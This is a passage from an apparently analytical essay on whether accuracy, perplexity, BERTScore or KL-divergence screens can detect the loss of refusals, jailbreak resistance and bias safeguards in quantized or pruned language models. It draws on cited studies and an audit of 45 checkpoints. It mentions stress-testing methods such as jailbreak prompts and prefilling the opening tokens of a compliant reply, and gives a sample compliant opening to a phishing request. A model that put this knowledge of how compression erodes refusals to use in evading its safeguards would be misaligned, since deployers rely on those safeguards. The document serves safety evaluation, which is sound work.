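$J$ is resistance to jailbreaks, $X$ is the ability to avoid over-refusal, $M$ is the refusal of requests for misuse, and the zeros mark the uncompressed model. Across 17 compressed models, the rank correlation between retained performance and this score was −0.04. The correlation was 0.33 for privacy and 0.36 for fairness, and none of the three was statistically significant. But retained performance did correlate with truthfulness (0.73), robustness (0.86) and ethics (0.90). Von Rad and colleagues conclude that developers can't infer safety from accuracy and have to test it.

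The separate results for Llama 3.1 8B show what the combined score leaves out. (GSM8K is a test of arithmetic word problems. Higher is better in every column.)

| Version | MMLU | GSM8K | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding over-refusal | Refusing misuse | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.38 | 76.80 | 86.97 | 57.00 | 86.97 | 100 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 61.22 | 73.31 | 77.85 | 59.50 | 87.14 | 98.03 |
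| GPTQ, 4-bit | 61.36 | 71.57 | 37.00 | 62.00 | 88.67 | 84.42 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 58.80 | 73.11 | 92.36 | 56.50 | 87.31 | 101.90 |
| Wanda, 50% | 40.59 | 19.48 | 90.97 | 61.50 | 77.85 | 100.67 |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 27.57 | 4.40 | 90.97 | 65.00 | 59.54 | 95.70 |
| Minitron-Depth | 60.87 | 29.95 | 87.90 | 66.50 | 35.95 | 86.36 |

The GPTQ and Minitron-Depth models have similar safety scores, but GPTQ kept its refusals of misuse and lost resistance to jailbreaks, while Minitron-Depth did the reverse. The 50% Wanda model scores slightly above the original even though it refuses misuse 9 points less often, partly because it also declines fewer harmless requests, which raises the score.

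The correlation of −0.04 similarly combines conflicting results. Correlating each model's average on the four published performance scores with its safety score reproduces that figure. Using only one part of the safety score gives about −0.57 for jailbreak resistance and 0.83 for refusing misuse. Models that kept more of their quality also tended to keep more of their direct refusals, as a defender of screening would expect, but they tended to resist jailbreaks less well, which brought the overall correlation close to zero.

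Those jailbreak results are the least reliable part of the data. Von Rad and colleagues compared their automatic judge with human labels and found agreement on only 8 of 13 jailbreak responses, partly because jailbreaks that demand odd spelling or formats confused it. They advise caution about the absolute rates. The table may also contain a mistake made in compiling the results. Of its 19 jailbreak scores, including those for the two original models, 13 also appear to two decimals in the misuse column, almost always for a different model. For example, 90.97 is the jailbreak score of three pruned Llama models and the misuse score of the original Qwen. This overlap is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Until somebody rechecks the column, neither the −0.04 nor the fall to 37.00 for GPTQ is strong evidence.

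The misuse results are more trustworthy, since the judge agreed with people on all 13 misuse responses sampled. The score for refusing misuse changed by between −3.1 and +1.7 points in the six quantized models, but fell by between 5 and 51 points in the eleven pruned or distilled models. All eleven also lost at least 10 points on GSM8K, so a quality screen that included arithmetic would have rejected all of them. A screen based on MMLU alone would have passed Minitron-Depth, which lost half a point on MMLU and 51 points on refusing misuse.

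Retraining can restore quality without restoring safety. Xu and colleagues pruned half of Llama 2 7B and compared instruction training before pruning with instruction training after it. Models trained after pruning scored between 5.03 and 5.25 on MT-Bench, while those trained before pruning scored between 2.14 and 4.12. The higher-scoring models wrote less toxic text but relied more on stereotypes overall.

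Quantization is also far more practical, which probably explains why most later studies concentrate on it. Von Rad and colleagues found that GPTQ took 10 minutes and reduced the file for Llama 3.1 8B from 14.96 to 5.40 gigabytes. The pruned files stayed at 14.96 gigabytes, because a stored zero takes as much space as any other number. Von Rad and colleagues estimate that training each Minitron model took 120 to 140 hours on a cluster of about 256 processors. Quantized models are also harder to screen for safety, because their quality scores often barely change.

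### New stereotypes at lower precision

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, studied quantization at five levels of precision instead of comparing one compressed version with the original. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) on 12,148 BBQ questions whose right answer is always "unknown". They asked each question five times with some randomness in the sampling, which produced 911,100 responses.

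On average, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% at 16 bits to 24.2% at 3 bits. Rath and Maliakkal then looked at individual questions. They selected those on which the uncompressed model never gave the stereotyped answer in five attempts, and counted a question as newly biased if the compressed model gave it at least once. The table sets this share against the rise in perplexity:

| Model | Perplexity, 4-bit | Newly biased, 4-bit | Perplexity, 3-bit | Newly biased, 3-bit |
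|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +4.0% | 2.2% | +27.5% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | +2.8% | 5.6% | +10.2% | 17.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | +10.5% | 3.4% | +83.3% | 21.1% |

Rath and Maliakkal call the new biases invisible to standard quality metrics. They write in their abstract that perplexity rose by less than 3% at 4 bits in all three models, but in their results this is true only of Mistral. Perplexity rose by 10.5% in Phi-3.5-mini, which is large enough to notice.

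Comparing the models gives stronger support for testing safety directly. Within each model, perplexity and new biases both grew as precision fell from 4 bits to 3, but the relationship between them differed across models. At 3 bits, Qwen's perplexity rose almost three times as much as Mistral's in percentage terms, yet Qwen developed about a third as many new biases. A perplexity limit that works for Qwen would therefore be far too loose for Mistral. Mistral's perplexity rose by only 0.45, from 4.37 to 4.82, so a team that accepted an increase of up to 0.5, which is usual at 4 bits, would have approved the 3-bit Mistral model.

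The counts include some noise. With random sampling, a few questions would look newly biased even if the same uncompressed model answered them again, and Rath and Maliakkal didn't rerun it to check. Only 0.1% to 0.9% of questions changed at 8 bits, which suggests that the noise is small compared with the figures for 3 bits. They also didn't report how many responses their software failed to read at each compression level.

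They attribute the rise to the models losing the ability to withhold judgement. The share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%, and they argue that the models fell back on associations from their original training. General confusion could account for part of this. A model that guessed at random among the three answers would pick the stereotyped one a third of the time, so any model that starts below a third will drift upward as it breaks down. Consistent with this, questions that the models gave stereotyped answers to at full precision became less biased at 3 bits. But Mistral at 3 bits chose the stereotyped answer more than a third of the time, which random guessing alone doesn't explain.

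The wrong direct test can also miss this kind of change. In *QuantiBias* (2026), the rate at which one series of compressed versions endorsed stereotypes rose from 4.2% to 5.3% to 7.8% as precision fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 to 1.1 bits, while results on short-form safeguards stayed flat. The paper acknowledges that three points establish little more than a direction.

### What a defender of screening can reply

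Most of these studies show that compression changes safety, or that averages of safety and quality are poorly correlated. Neither finding tests the screening rule, and many of the worst results come from checkpoints the rule would have rejected, such as 3-bit GPTQ or heavily pruned models. The nearest counterexamples are all weak. Minitron-Depth passes only if MMLU is the only test, the 3-bit Mistral model passes only under a generous perplexity limit, and the evidence for the GPTQ version of Llama 3.1 8B depends on the doubtful jailbreak column.

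A defender could also narrow the claim to say that the screen was meant to protect only refusals. Stereotypes would then need their own test, but direct refusals would not. Von Rad and colleagues' misuse results fit this narrower claim. Five of their six quantized models stayed within 2 points of the baseline on MMLU, and none of those five lost as much as 4 points on refusing misuse.

Five models are far too few to support a rule, though. If a share $p$ of all such checkpoints had lost their refusals, the chance of seeing none among five independent ones would be $(1-p)^5$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 45%. The result is therefore compatible with a screen failure rate anywhere from almost zero to nearly half. Narrowing that range takes many more checkpoints with both measurements, as in Kadadekar's audit, which applies the screening rule itself.

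The narrower claim also complicates the case for direct tests. If refusals, jailbreak resistance and stereotypes can change independently, a refusal test can't stand in for tests of the other two any more than BERTScore can. A publisher with 14 compressed versions of one model would need to run several safety tests on each, which gives it a strong reason to look for a substitute that takes less work.

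## The case for comparing outputs with the uncompressed model

A publisher who compresses a model can often rely on safety tests that the original developer has already run, but still needs to know whether the compressed checkpoint behaves like the original. A third position holds that similarity can be informative here if the publisher compares the checkpoint with the uncompressed model on prompts where safety is at stake. It accepts that perplexity on Wikipedia, or BERTScore against somebody else's reference answers, gives no assurance about refusals. If the uncompressed model is unsafe, a checkpoint that behaves identically will be unsafe too.

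Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that evaluators should measure how far a compressed model differs from the original, because the goal of compression is a cheaper model that can replace the original without users noticing. *Capability metrics*, such as accuracy and perplexity, score each model alone, while *distance metrics* compare the two models' outputs directly.

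### Flips

Dutta and colleagues recommend measuring distance from the uncompressed model by the share of *flips*, answers that change from correct to incorrect or the reverse after compression. They tested six quantization schemes on Llama 2 and Yi chat models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. Across seven standard benchmarks, accuracy moved by 0 to 2%, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights kept flips negligible. When they pruned weights or removed whole layers instead, flips rose steadily while accuracy barely changed.

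Accuracy stays level only if about as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. This balance seems odd, because a wrong answer to a four-choice question can change to any of three others, only one of which is right. Dutta and colleagues explain it with the *top margin*, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. On MMLU, the average margin of Llama 2 70B was 0.758 when it was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. Small errors from compression are more likely to change answers with narrow margins, so one 4-bit version changed 13.2% of the wrong answers and only 5.0% of the right ones.

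Dutta and colleagues also computed the KL divergence between the compressed and uncompressed models at every token of every answer option. On MMLU, its Spearman correlation with flips was 0.981, so a publisher could use either one to rank compressed models on that test. But none of the benchmarks contained harmful requests, and they call flips only a warning sign that may or may not come with worse performance.

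For refusals, a flip is a prompt on which one model declines and the other complies. Let $a$ be the share of prompts that go from refusal to compliance and $b$ the share that go the other way. Then

$$\Delta S = b - a, \qquad \text{flips} = a + b, \qquad |\Delta S| \leq \text{flips}$$

If 3% of prompts flip, the refusal rate can't have fallen by more than 3 points. But an unchanged refusal rate doesn't show that few prompts flipped, since 8% could have flipped in each direction. The same count works for other kinds of compression, and *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) uses it to find the layers where a compressed cache does the most damage. Counting refusal flips requires running a refusal test on both models, so it gives a publisher more information than a direct test but doesn't save any work.

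### Bias flips behind level scores

The largest count of flips on a safety-related behaviour concerns social bias. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) quantized ten models in five ways each and compared 5.1 million responses on 13 datasets. To test whether a dataset's overall bias score had changed, they randomly swapped responses between the original and the compressed model a thousand times and checked how often this produced a difference as large as the one they had observed. After they corrected for the number of tests, only 11.4% of the changes in overall scores were statistically significant.

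Many individual responses changed even where the overall score did not. On FMT10K, a test that uses multi-turn conversations, 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased. On BBQ and a test of word associations, 13% to 14% of responses flipped.

The 21% is the less certain of these figures. Hua and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to label free-text responses, and their checks showed that on some datasets only 40% to 55% of the changes it flagged were real. They read the BBQ and word-association answers directly from the model's probabilities, so classifier errors can't have inflated the number of flips there.

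Flips can also cancel out between groups of people. In the quantized versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, biased answers about short people became 10.3% less common while those about men became 7% more common. (Hua and colleagues mention a gap of up to 33 points within the same model, but the two extremes they report, −14.1% and +18.6%, come from models of different sizes.)

As with Dutta and colleagues' margins, uncertainty predicted which responses would change. Responses on which the original model was very unsure flipped 10% to 20% of the time, and on most datasets fewer than 2% of confident ones did. When Hua and colleagues trained a model to be less certain before quantizing it, more of its responses flipped. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) puts this into a formula for models that score or judge text. If quantization adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a decision with margin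 $m$, then

$$P(\text{flip} \mid m) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin of half a standard deviation gives a 31% chance of a flip, and a margin of three gives about 0.1%. For the reward models in that paper, at least 88.9% of flips occurred at margins below two standard deviations in every setting.

This suggests that a model that refuses by a wide margin should keep refusing after compression. A publisher could measure those margins before compressing the model. However, the formula assumes that the noise has no preferred direction. An error that pushes many refusals in the same direction could do far more harm than random noise of the same size.

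### Flips without a shift

Label flips don't by themselves show that compression has made a model less safe. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured how many labels change under 8-bit compression, which is so mild that it should hardly matter. The test supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to a harmful request and let the model continue. Rerunning two models with their original weights reproduced every reply exactly. Compressing the study's three models to 8 bits changed the label on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, but the rates of harmful replies moved by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, all within the margin of error.

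Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, found a similar problem on ordinary tasks. Across 28 quantized versions of one Qwen model, those with higher KL divergence from the original tended to score lower on benchmarks (correlation −0.72). Among the 17 versions closest to the original, that correlation was zero. KL divergence still tracked how many answers had changed in that group (correlation 0.94), but not whether they had changed for the better.

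That rules out using KL divergence to rank good checkpoints by quality. It matters less for a safety check, because a checkpoint that changes few refusals can't have lost many. But a distance metric can raise false alarms. In Kaya's tests, the 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B complied with jailbreak prompts 10.3 percentage points less often than the original, and a distance metric would flag it just as it would flag a checkpoint that had become more compliant.

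### From KL divergence to a limit on lost refusals

A publisher can turn KL divergence into a guarantee about refusals if the first few tokens of a response determine whether it is a refusal. For a given harmful prompt, let $P$ be the baseline's probability distribution over the first $k$ tokens of its response, and $Q$ the checkpoint's. Let $A$ be the set of openings that lead to refusals, so that $P(A)$ and $Q(A)$ are the two models' probabilities of refusing.

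The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they have on any set of outcomes:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \max_{A} \, |P(A) - Q(A)| = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{y} |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

Refusals are one such set, so the probability of refusing can't change by more than this distance. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) prove in *Accuracy is Not Enough* that sorting tokens into answer classes never increases the total variation distance, which is the same step in a different form.

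Two standard results connect this to KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality states that total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. The chain rule states that the KL divergence over an opening is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, averaged over openings that the baseline would write. With an average of $d$ per token,

$$|P(A) - Q(A)| \;\leq\; \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q)}{2}} \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{k\,d}{2}}$$

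Suppose $d$ is 0.004 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. Over five tokens the total is 0.02 nats, and the square root of half of that is 0.10, so the probability of refusing can fall by at most 10 percentage points. Over 200 tokens the total is 0.8 nats and the limit is 63 points. The same limits hold for the refusal rate over a set of prompts if $d$ is the average over that set, because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average.

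The table shows the limit, in percentage points, for three levels of divergence. The second is Unsloth's figure for Gemma 3 27B at Q4_K_XL. The third is the median that Felicio (2026) measured for plain 4-bit rounding across a range of open models in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*. Neither was measured on harmful prompts, so those rows only show the limits that typical divergences would imply.

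| KL divergence per token | 1 token | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 4.5 | 10 | 20 | 63 |
| 0.024 | 11 | 24 | 49 | no limit |
| 0.108 | 23 | 52 | no limit | no limit |

To use the bound, a publisher samples openings from the baseline, feeds the same tokens to both models and compares their probabilities at each step. This takes much less work than a safety test because the compressed checkpoint doesn't have to generate text and nobody has to label responses. But at the divergences typical of 4-bit models, the bound allows for a far larger loss of refusals than anyone would accept, so it could clear only checkpoints that stay unusually close to the baseline.

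The bound is also a worst case. Qamar and colleagues measured a total variation distance of 0.560 at the next token for a 4-bit version of Teuken 7B on questions about everyday physics, but only 4.84% of its answers flipped. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, since the flips concern whole answers, but much of the probability evidently moved between tokens without changing the answer. A compressed model might likewise begin a refusal with "I can't" instead of "I'm sorry", which would raise the divergence without making the model less safe.

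### Whether a few tokens settle a refusal

The comparison depends heavily on the choice of $k$. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) provides evidence for a small $k$. It compares safety-trained models with their versions from before that training, and the KL divergence between them is largely in the first few tokens of the response. Even a model without safety training becomes about as safe as a trained one if it is made to begin its response with a refusal.

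This pattern is typical of current training methods, but models can depart from it. In many of its replies in Kaya's test, Qwen 2.5 3B began to refuse after the supplied opening and then started to comply anyway. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a reasoning model for safety in a way that keeps its divergence from the base model high throughout the response. If a model writes hundreds of tokens of reasoning before refusing or complying, $k$ would have to cover all of them, and the bound would be useless.

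### Harmful prompts and greedy decoding

The bound applies only to the prompts on which the publisher measured the divergence, so a divergence measured on Wikipedia text can't support it. In one of Kaya's experiments, a version of Llama 3.2 3B had half the rounding error of the 4-bit version. Its log-likelihood on the original model's replies to harmless prompts fell by 0.005 nats per token, a change that a perplexity test would probably miss. Yet its compliance rate on jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 percentage points. The model became more cautious in this case, but an increase in compliance would have been no easier to detect from the harmless replies.

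Felicio's results suggest that no fixed conversion could fix this. In 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, the share of positions at which the top token changed was close to the total variation distance, with a median ratio of 1.05. The share also followed the square root of KL divergence, but multiplied by a factor that varied fourfold between models and texts. When Felicio compared pairs of copies across models and texts, the copy with the lower KL divergence had more changed tokens in 10.8% of pairs, while the copy with the lower total variation had more in 1.3%. A publisher who wants others to compare its numbers should therefore report total variation, although Felicio didn't test harmful prompts either.

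Where in the response the publisher measures divergence also matters. An average of 0.004 nats per token over 200-token replies adds up to 0.8 nats per reply. All of it could lie in the first five tokens, so the limit on the change in refusal rate is 63 points. To claim a limit of 10 points, the publisher has to measure the opening separately. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) objects that even at a single position, KL divergence over the full vocabulary treats every candidate for the next token equally, although the signal that matters for safety is often sparse. The bound still holds, because it already assumes that all of the divergence affects refusals.

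The bound covers sampled output, where the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. Many evaluations use *greedy decoding*, where the model always takes the most probable token. Suppose the baseline starts its reply with "I" and then refuses with probability 0.51, and starts with "Sure" and then complies with probability 0.49. In the checkpoint, these probabilities are swapped. The KL divergence is only 0.0008 nats, and the bound limits the change in sampled refusals to 2 percentage points. Under greedy decoding, however, the baseline always refuses this request and the checkpoint always complies. If every prompt were like this one, the refusal rate under greedy decoding would drop from 100% to zero.

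Felicio proves that if the top token at some position changes, the total variation distance there must be at least half the baseline's lead, which is the gap in probability between its first and second choices. A baseline that starts with "I" at 0.95 and "Sure" at 0.04 has a lead of 0.91, so no checkpoint within a distance of 0.45 can begin differently. If the distance is less than half the lead at each of the first $k$ tokens, both models write the same opening. A publisher who has both models running can compare the openings directly and then only needs to judge the responses where they differ.

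### Text similarity on the same prompts

A publisher might hope to skip the probabilities and apply BERTScore or ROUGE-L to the responses themselves, with the baseline's response to each harmful prompt as the reference. This removes two faults of the usual quality screen, the outside references and the harmless prompts. It still can't tell a reworded refusal from a lost one. Suppose the baseline answers a request with "I cannot help you write a phishing email to a bank's customers." Here are two possible responses from a checkpoint:

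| Checkpoint's response | Type | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, but that would be fraud, so I must decline." | refusal | 0.09 |
| "I can help you write a phishing email to a bank's customers." | compliance | 0.92 |

The refusal shares one word with the reference, while the compliant reply shares 11 of 12 in the same order. A real compliant reply would go on to write the email, and the added words would lower its score because they match nothing in the reference. With 60 more words, it would still score 0.26. It would have to be 230 words long to score as low as the refusal.

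BERTScore should narrow this gap because it is designed to recognise paraphrases. On the outputs of 363 translation and image-captioning systems, it agreed with human ratings better than earlier metrics did (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019, *BERTScore*). It would probably treat "must decline" as partly similar to "cannot". I still expect it to rank the compliance higher, because all but one of its words have an exact counterpart in nearly the same context.

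The one word that differs is a negation, which BERTScore handles badly. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes two earlier tests. The first used only 20 pairs of sentences and their negations, and metrics built on the language model BERT, including BERTScore, rated them as highly similar. In the second, the metrics' scores fell for sentences altered in other ways but stayed relatively high for negated sentences, far from human ratings. Both tests used general sentences rather than refusals.

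Rewording is also far more common than a change of decision. In Kaya's 8-bit tests, only 8%, 35% and 7% of the three models' replies matched the original word for word, but about 90% or more of prompts kept their label, so most differences in wording didn't affect safety. Rewording can raise KL divergence too, but on the right prompts this only causes false alarms. Text similarity can also miss a lost refusal, as with the phishing email. To avoid both errors, the publisher would have to check whether each pair of responses reflects the same decision, which requires a judge model or a person, just as a refusal test does.

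## Whether the correlation holds across models and compression methods

A quality screen has to work for models and compression methods that weren't used to set its tolerance. Kadadekar's audit allows a direct test of this because it includes a BERTScore and a refusal rate for each of 45 compressed checkpoints and their six baselines.

### The audit's models and prompts

The six models are Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Mistral 7B, and Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2. The four smaller models have a 16-bit baseline and six GGUF levels, from Q8_0 down to Q2_K. The two 7B models had no 16-bit version in the GGUF software, so Q8_0 is their baseline, and the audit doesn't measure any damage from 8-bit storage. That makes 40 GGUF checkpoints. Kadadekar added five AWQ and six GPTQ checkpoints. Phi-2 has no AWQ version because the AWQ tool couldn't handle its layer layout.

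Every checkpoint of a model received the same prompts and answered with greedy decoding. The safety set in Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026) has 100 direct requests from AdvBench, 120 jailbreak prompts, 50 TruthfulQA questions and 198 BBQ questions. The refusal rate covers the 220 AdvBench and jailbreak prompts, so it combines refusal of direct requests with resistance to jailbreaks. Each prompt counts for 0.45 percentage points, so a 10-point fall means 22 fewer refusals.

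The GPTQ models also refuse fewer direct harmful requests, so jailbreak prompts alone don't explain the drop in refusals on the mixture. Another table from Banterhearts appears to cover only AdvBench, since all its refusal figures are whole numbers, as they would be with 100 prompts. In that table, the refusal rate falls by 59 points for the GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 68.18 on the mixture, and by 90 points for the GPTQ version of Phi-2, compared with 55.45.

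### Nine hidden-danger checkpoints

Nine checkpoints meet Kadadekar's rule for a hidden danger (BERTScore down by at most 2 points, refusals counted by keyword down by at least 10). Mistral 7B at Q2_K is the one near case, with the same loss of refusals but a drop in BERTScore of between 2 and 5 points:

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Refusal rate, baseline to checkpoint | Change in refusal rate |
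|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | 93.6% to 25.5% | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | 93.6% to 31.8% | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | 58.6% to 3.2% | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | 76.4% to 53.6% | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | 76.4% to 55.5% | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | 23.6% to 7.7% | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | 93.6% to 80.0% | −13.64 |
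| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | 23.6% to 11.4% | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | 93.2% to 80.9% | −12.27 |
| Mistral 7B (near case) | Q2_K | −2.12 | 23.6% to 12.3% | −11.36 |

The nine come from five of the six models and from all four model families, so this isn't a peculiarity of one developer's training. But they are not nine independent discoveries. Llama 3.2 1B supplies three of them, and the five largest falls all belong to models with at most 3.2 billion parameters. (Mistral's low starting rate is a matter of labelling. The judge model put it at 91.3%.)

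Chance in the choice of prompts can't easily explain the smaller falls. Banterhearts gives 18.3 points as the smallest change its refusal tests could reliably detect, and four of the nine falls are smaller than that. This threshold looks too strict for samples of 220 prompts. Qwen2.5 7B went from 205 refusals to 178 at Q2_K, a fall of 12.3 points. Even if the two runs had used separate random samples of prompts, the margin of error on that difference would be only about plus or minus 6 points. That margin doesn't account for errors in the labels, which a larger sample wouldn't remove.

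The thresholds are less settled than they appear in the table. Kadadekar's paper allows BERTScore to drop by up to 2 points, while Banterhearts allows a drop of up to 3 points in one place and a change of up to 3 points in either direction in another. If a 3-point drop were allowed, the near case would become a tenth hidden-danger checkpoint. If the 3-point limit applied in both directions, three of the worst failures would leave the list because their BERTScores rose by more than 3 points. Banterhearts reports setting the two-sided limit before analysing the AWQ and GPTQ data, but its table still lists those three as hidden dangers.

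Requiring a loss of at least 15 points on refusal would shorten the list to six checkpoints, and requiring at least 20 would shorten it to five, all of them quantized with AWQ or GPTQ.

One checkpoint, Llama 3.2 3B at Q4_K_M, is exactly at the threshold for a hidden danger. Its refusals fell from 168 to 146, a drop of 10.00 points, while its BERTScore fell by 0.89. It meets the rule as Kadadekar states it, yet neither Kadadekar nor Banterhearts lists it. The omission may not matter, because the judge model counted every response as a refusal both before and after compression. But the claim that no Q4_K_M checkpoint is a hidden danger depends on whether a checkpoint exactly at the threshold counts.

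### Differences between formats

Seven of the nine use AWQ or GPTQ, although those formats make up only 11 of the 45 compressed checkpoints:

| Format | Compressed checkpoints | Hidden-danger | Largest fall in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 1.82 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 4.55 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 1.82 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 10.00 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 13.64 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 56.82 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 61.82 |
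| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 68.18 |

At Q5_K_M and above, none of the 16 checkpoints lost as much as 5 points. Kadadekar calls Q5_K_M a "conservative review floor", meaning that a team should still review a model compressed to that level but can expect little change. The result is encouraging, but with only 16 checkpoints it is still compatible with losses of 5 points or more in up to about 17% of cases. The checkpoints also come from only six models, so they are weaker evidence than 16 separate models would be.

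All 11 AWQ and GPTQ checkpoints lost more than 10 points on refusal, so the count of seven understates the problem with these formats. The other four are the AWQ and GPTQ versions of the two Qwen models, whose losses weren't hidden because their BERTScores fell too. In this data, use of either format always predicts a large loss of refusals, while BERTScore only separates the losses a quality test would have caught from those it would have missed.

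The number of bits doesn't explain the difference. Q3_K_S stores about 3.44 bits per weight and AWQ and GPTQ about 4, yet on all six models the Q3_K_S version kept more of its refusals. On Phi-2, the refusal rate fell by 2.27 points with Q3_K_S and by 55.45 points with GPTQ. Banterhearts concludes that AWQ and GPTQ are "categorically more dangerous" than Q4_K_M. That wording is too strong, because the comparison can't separate the effect of the formats from the effect of the software that ran them.

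Von Rad and colleagues also compressed Qwen 2.5 7B with AWQ and GPTQ, but the score for refusing misuse fell by no more than about 3 points in any of their six quantized models. In Banterhearts' audit, the same model's refusal score fell by about 14 points with AWQ and 19 with GPTQ. The prompts differ, and jailbreaks make up more than half of the audit's refusal set but aren't counted in the misuse score. Those differences might explain the gap, or the two teams' compressed files might behave differently. Either way, the audit alone doesn't establish that every AWQ or GPTQ model has lost its refusals.

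### Correlations within each model

A screen calibrated on one model can work for another only if quality and refusal rate move together in both. Banterhearts tested this by correlating the change in BERTScore with the change in refusal rate across each model's compressed versions. A positive correlation means the two tend to fall together, so low quality is a sign of lost refusals. A negative correlation means refusals tend to be lower where quality is higher. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed, in either direction, if the two were unrelated.

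| Model | Checkpoints | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | +0.935 | 0.001 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | +0.574 | 0.311 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | −0.275 | 0.510 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8 | −0.461 | 0.251 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 | −0.613 | 0.272 |
| Phi-2 | 7 | −0.694 | 0.084 |

Only the correlation for Qwen2.5 1.5B is statistically significant. The others rest on five to eight points each, and one or two extreme checkpoints can set the sign. These are the points for Llama 3.2 1B, where that happens, and for Qwen2.5 1.5B:

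| Format | Llama 3.2 1B, BERTScore | Llama 3.2 1B, refusal | Qwen2.5 1.5B, BERTScore | Qwen2.5 1.5B, refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | −0.15 | +0.91 | +0.15 | −0.91 |
| Q6_K | −0.48 | +0.45 | −1.41 | +1.36 |
| Q5_K_M | −0.67 | −1.82 | −0.78 | +3.18 |
| Q4_K_M | +1.88 | −3.18 | −2.62 | −4.09 |
| Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 | −1.75 | +0.45 |
| Q2_K | −9.61 | −56.82 | −14.23 | −50.00 |
| AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 | −13.67 | −24.55 |
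| GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 | −12.98 | −47.73 |

The correlation coefficient for changes in quality $x$ and changes in refusal $y$ is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages. Applying it to different subsets of the Llama 3.2 1B points gives very different answers. (Except for the −0.28, which matches Banterhearts' figure, these are our own arithmetic from the published points.)

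| Llama 3.2 1B checkpoints included | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The six GGUF checkpoints | +0.92 |
| All eight, with AWQ and GPTQ | −0.28 |
| All except Q2_K | −0.98 |

Across the six GGUF checkpoints, BERTScore correlates almost perfectly with refusal rate, but nearly all of that correlation comes from Q2_K. Its BERTScore is 8.27 points below the six-checkpoint average and its refusal rate is 44.47 points below. The product of those two gaps is 86% of the sum in the numerator of the correlation formula. Without Q2_K, the correlation among the other five is −0.51.

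Adding AWQ and GPTQ puts two checkpoints with high quality and very low refusal opposite Q2_K, with its low quality and low refusal, and they roughly cancel out. Dropping Q2_K then leaves a nearly perfect negative correlation. None of the three coefficients describes a stable property of Llama 3.2 1B. They record which compressed files somebody happened to test. (The judge model saw a fall of only 2.34 points at Q2_K, so even the point that produces the +0.92 is in doubt.)

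A negative correlation doesn't have the same cause in every model either. For Phi-2, most of it comes from the GPTQ version, and without that checkpoint the coefficient shrinks from −0.69 to −0.23. For Llama 3.2 3B, much of it comes from Q3_K_S, where quality fell but refusals rose above the original model's rate. A quality screen would have stopped that checkpoint anyway. A negative correlation can therefore come from a safety loss that the screen misses or from a false alarm.

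### Joint failures in Qwen2.5 1.5B

BERTScore works as a safety screen for Qwen2.5 1.5B. Three of the model's compressed versions (Q2_K, AWQ and GPTQ) lost at least 24 points on refusal, and BERTScore fell by about 13 to 14 points in all three. The other five moved by less than 5 points on refusal and less than 3 on BERTScore. A team that looked only at BERTScore would have correctly rejected the first three. With a tolerance of 2 points, it would also have rejected Q4_K_M, which lost only 4.09 points on refusal, but that would be a minor mistake.

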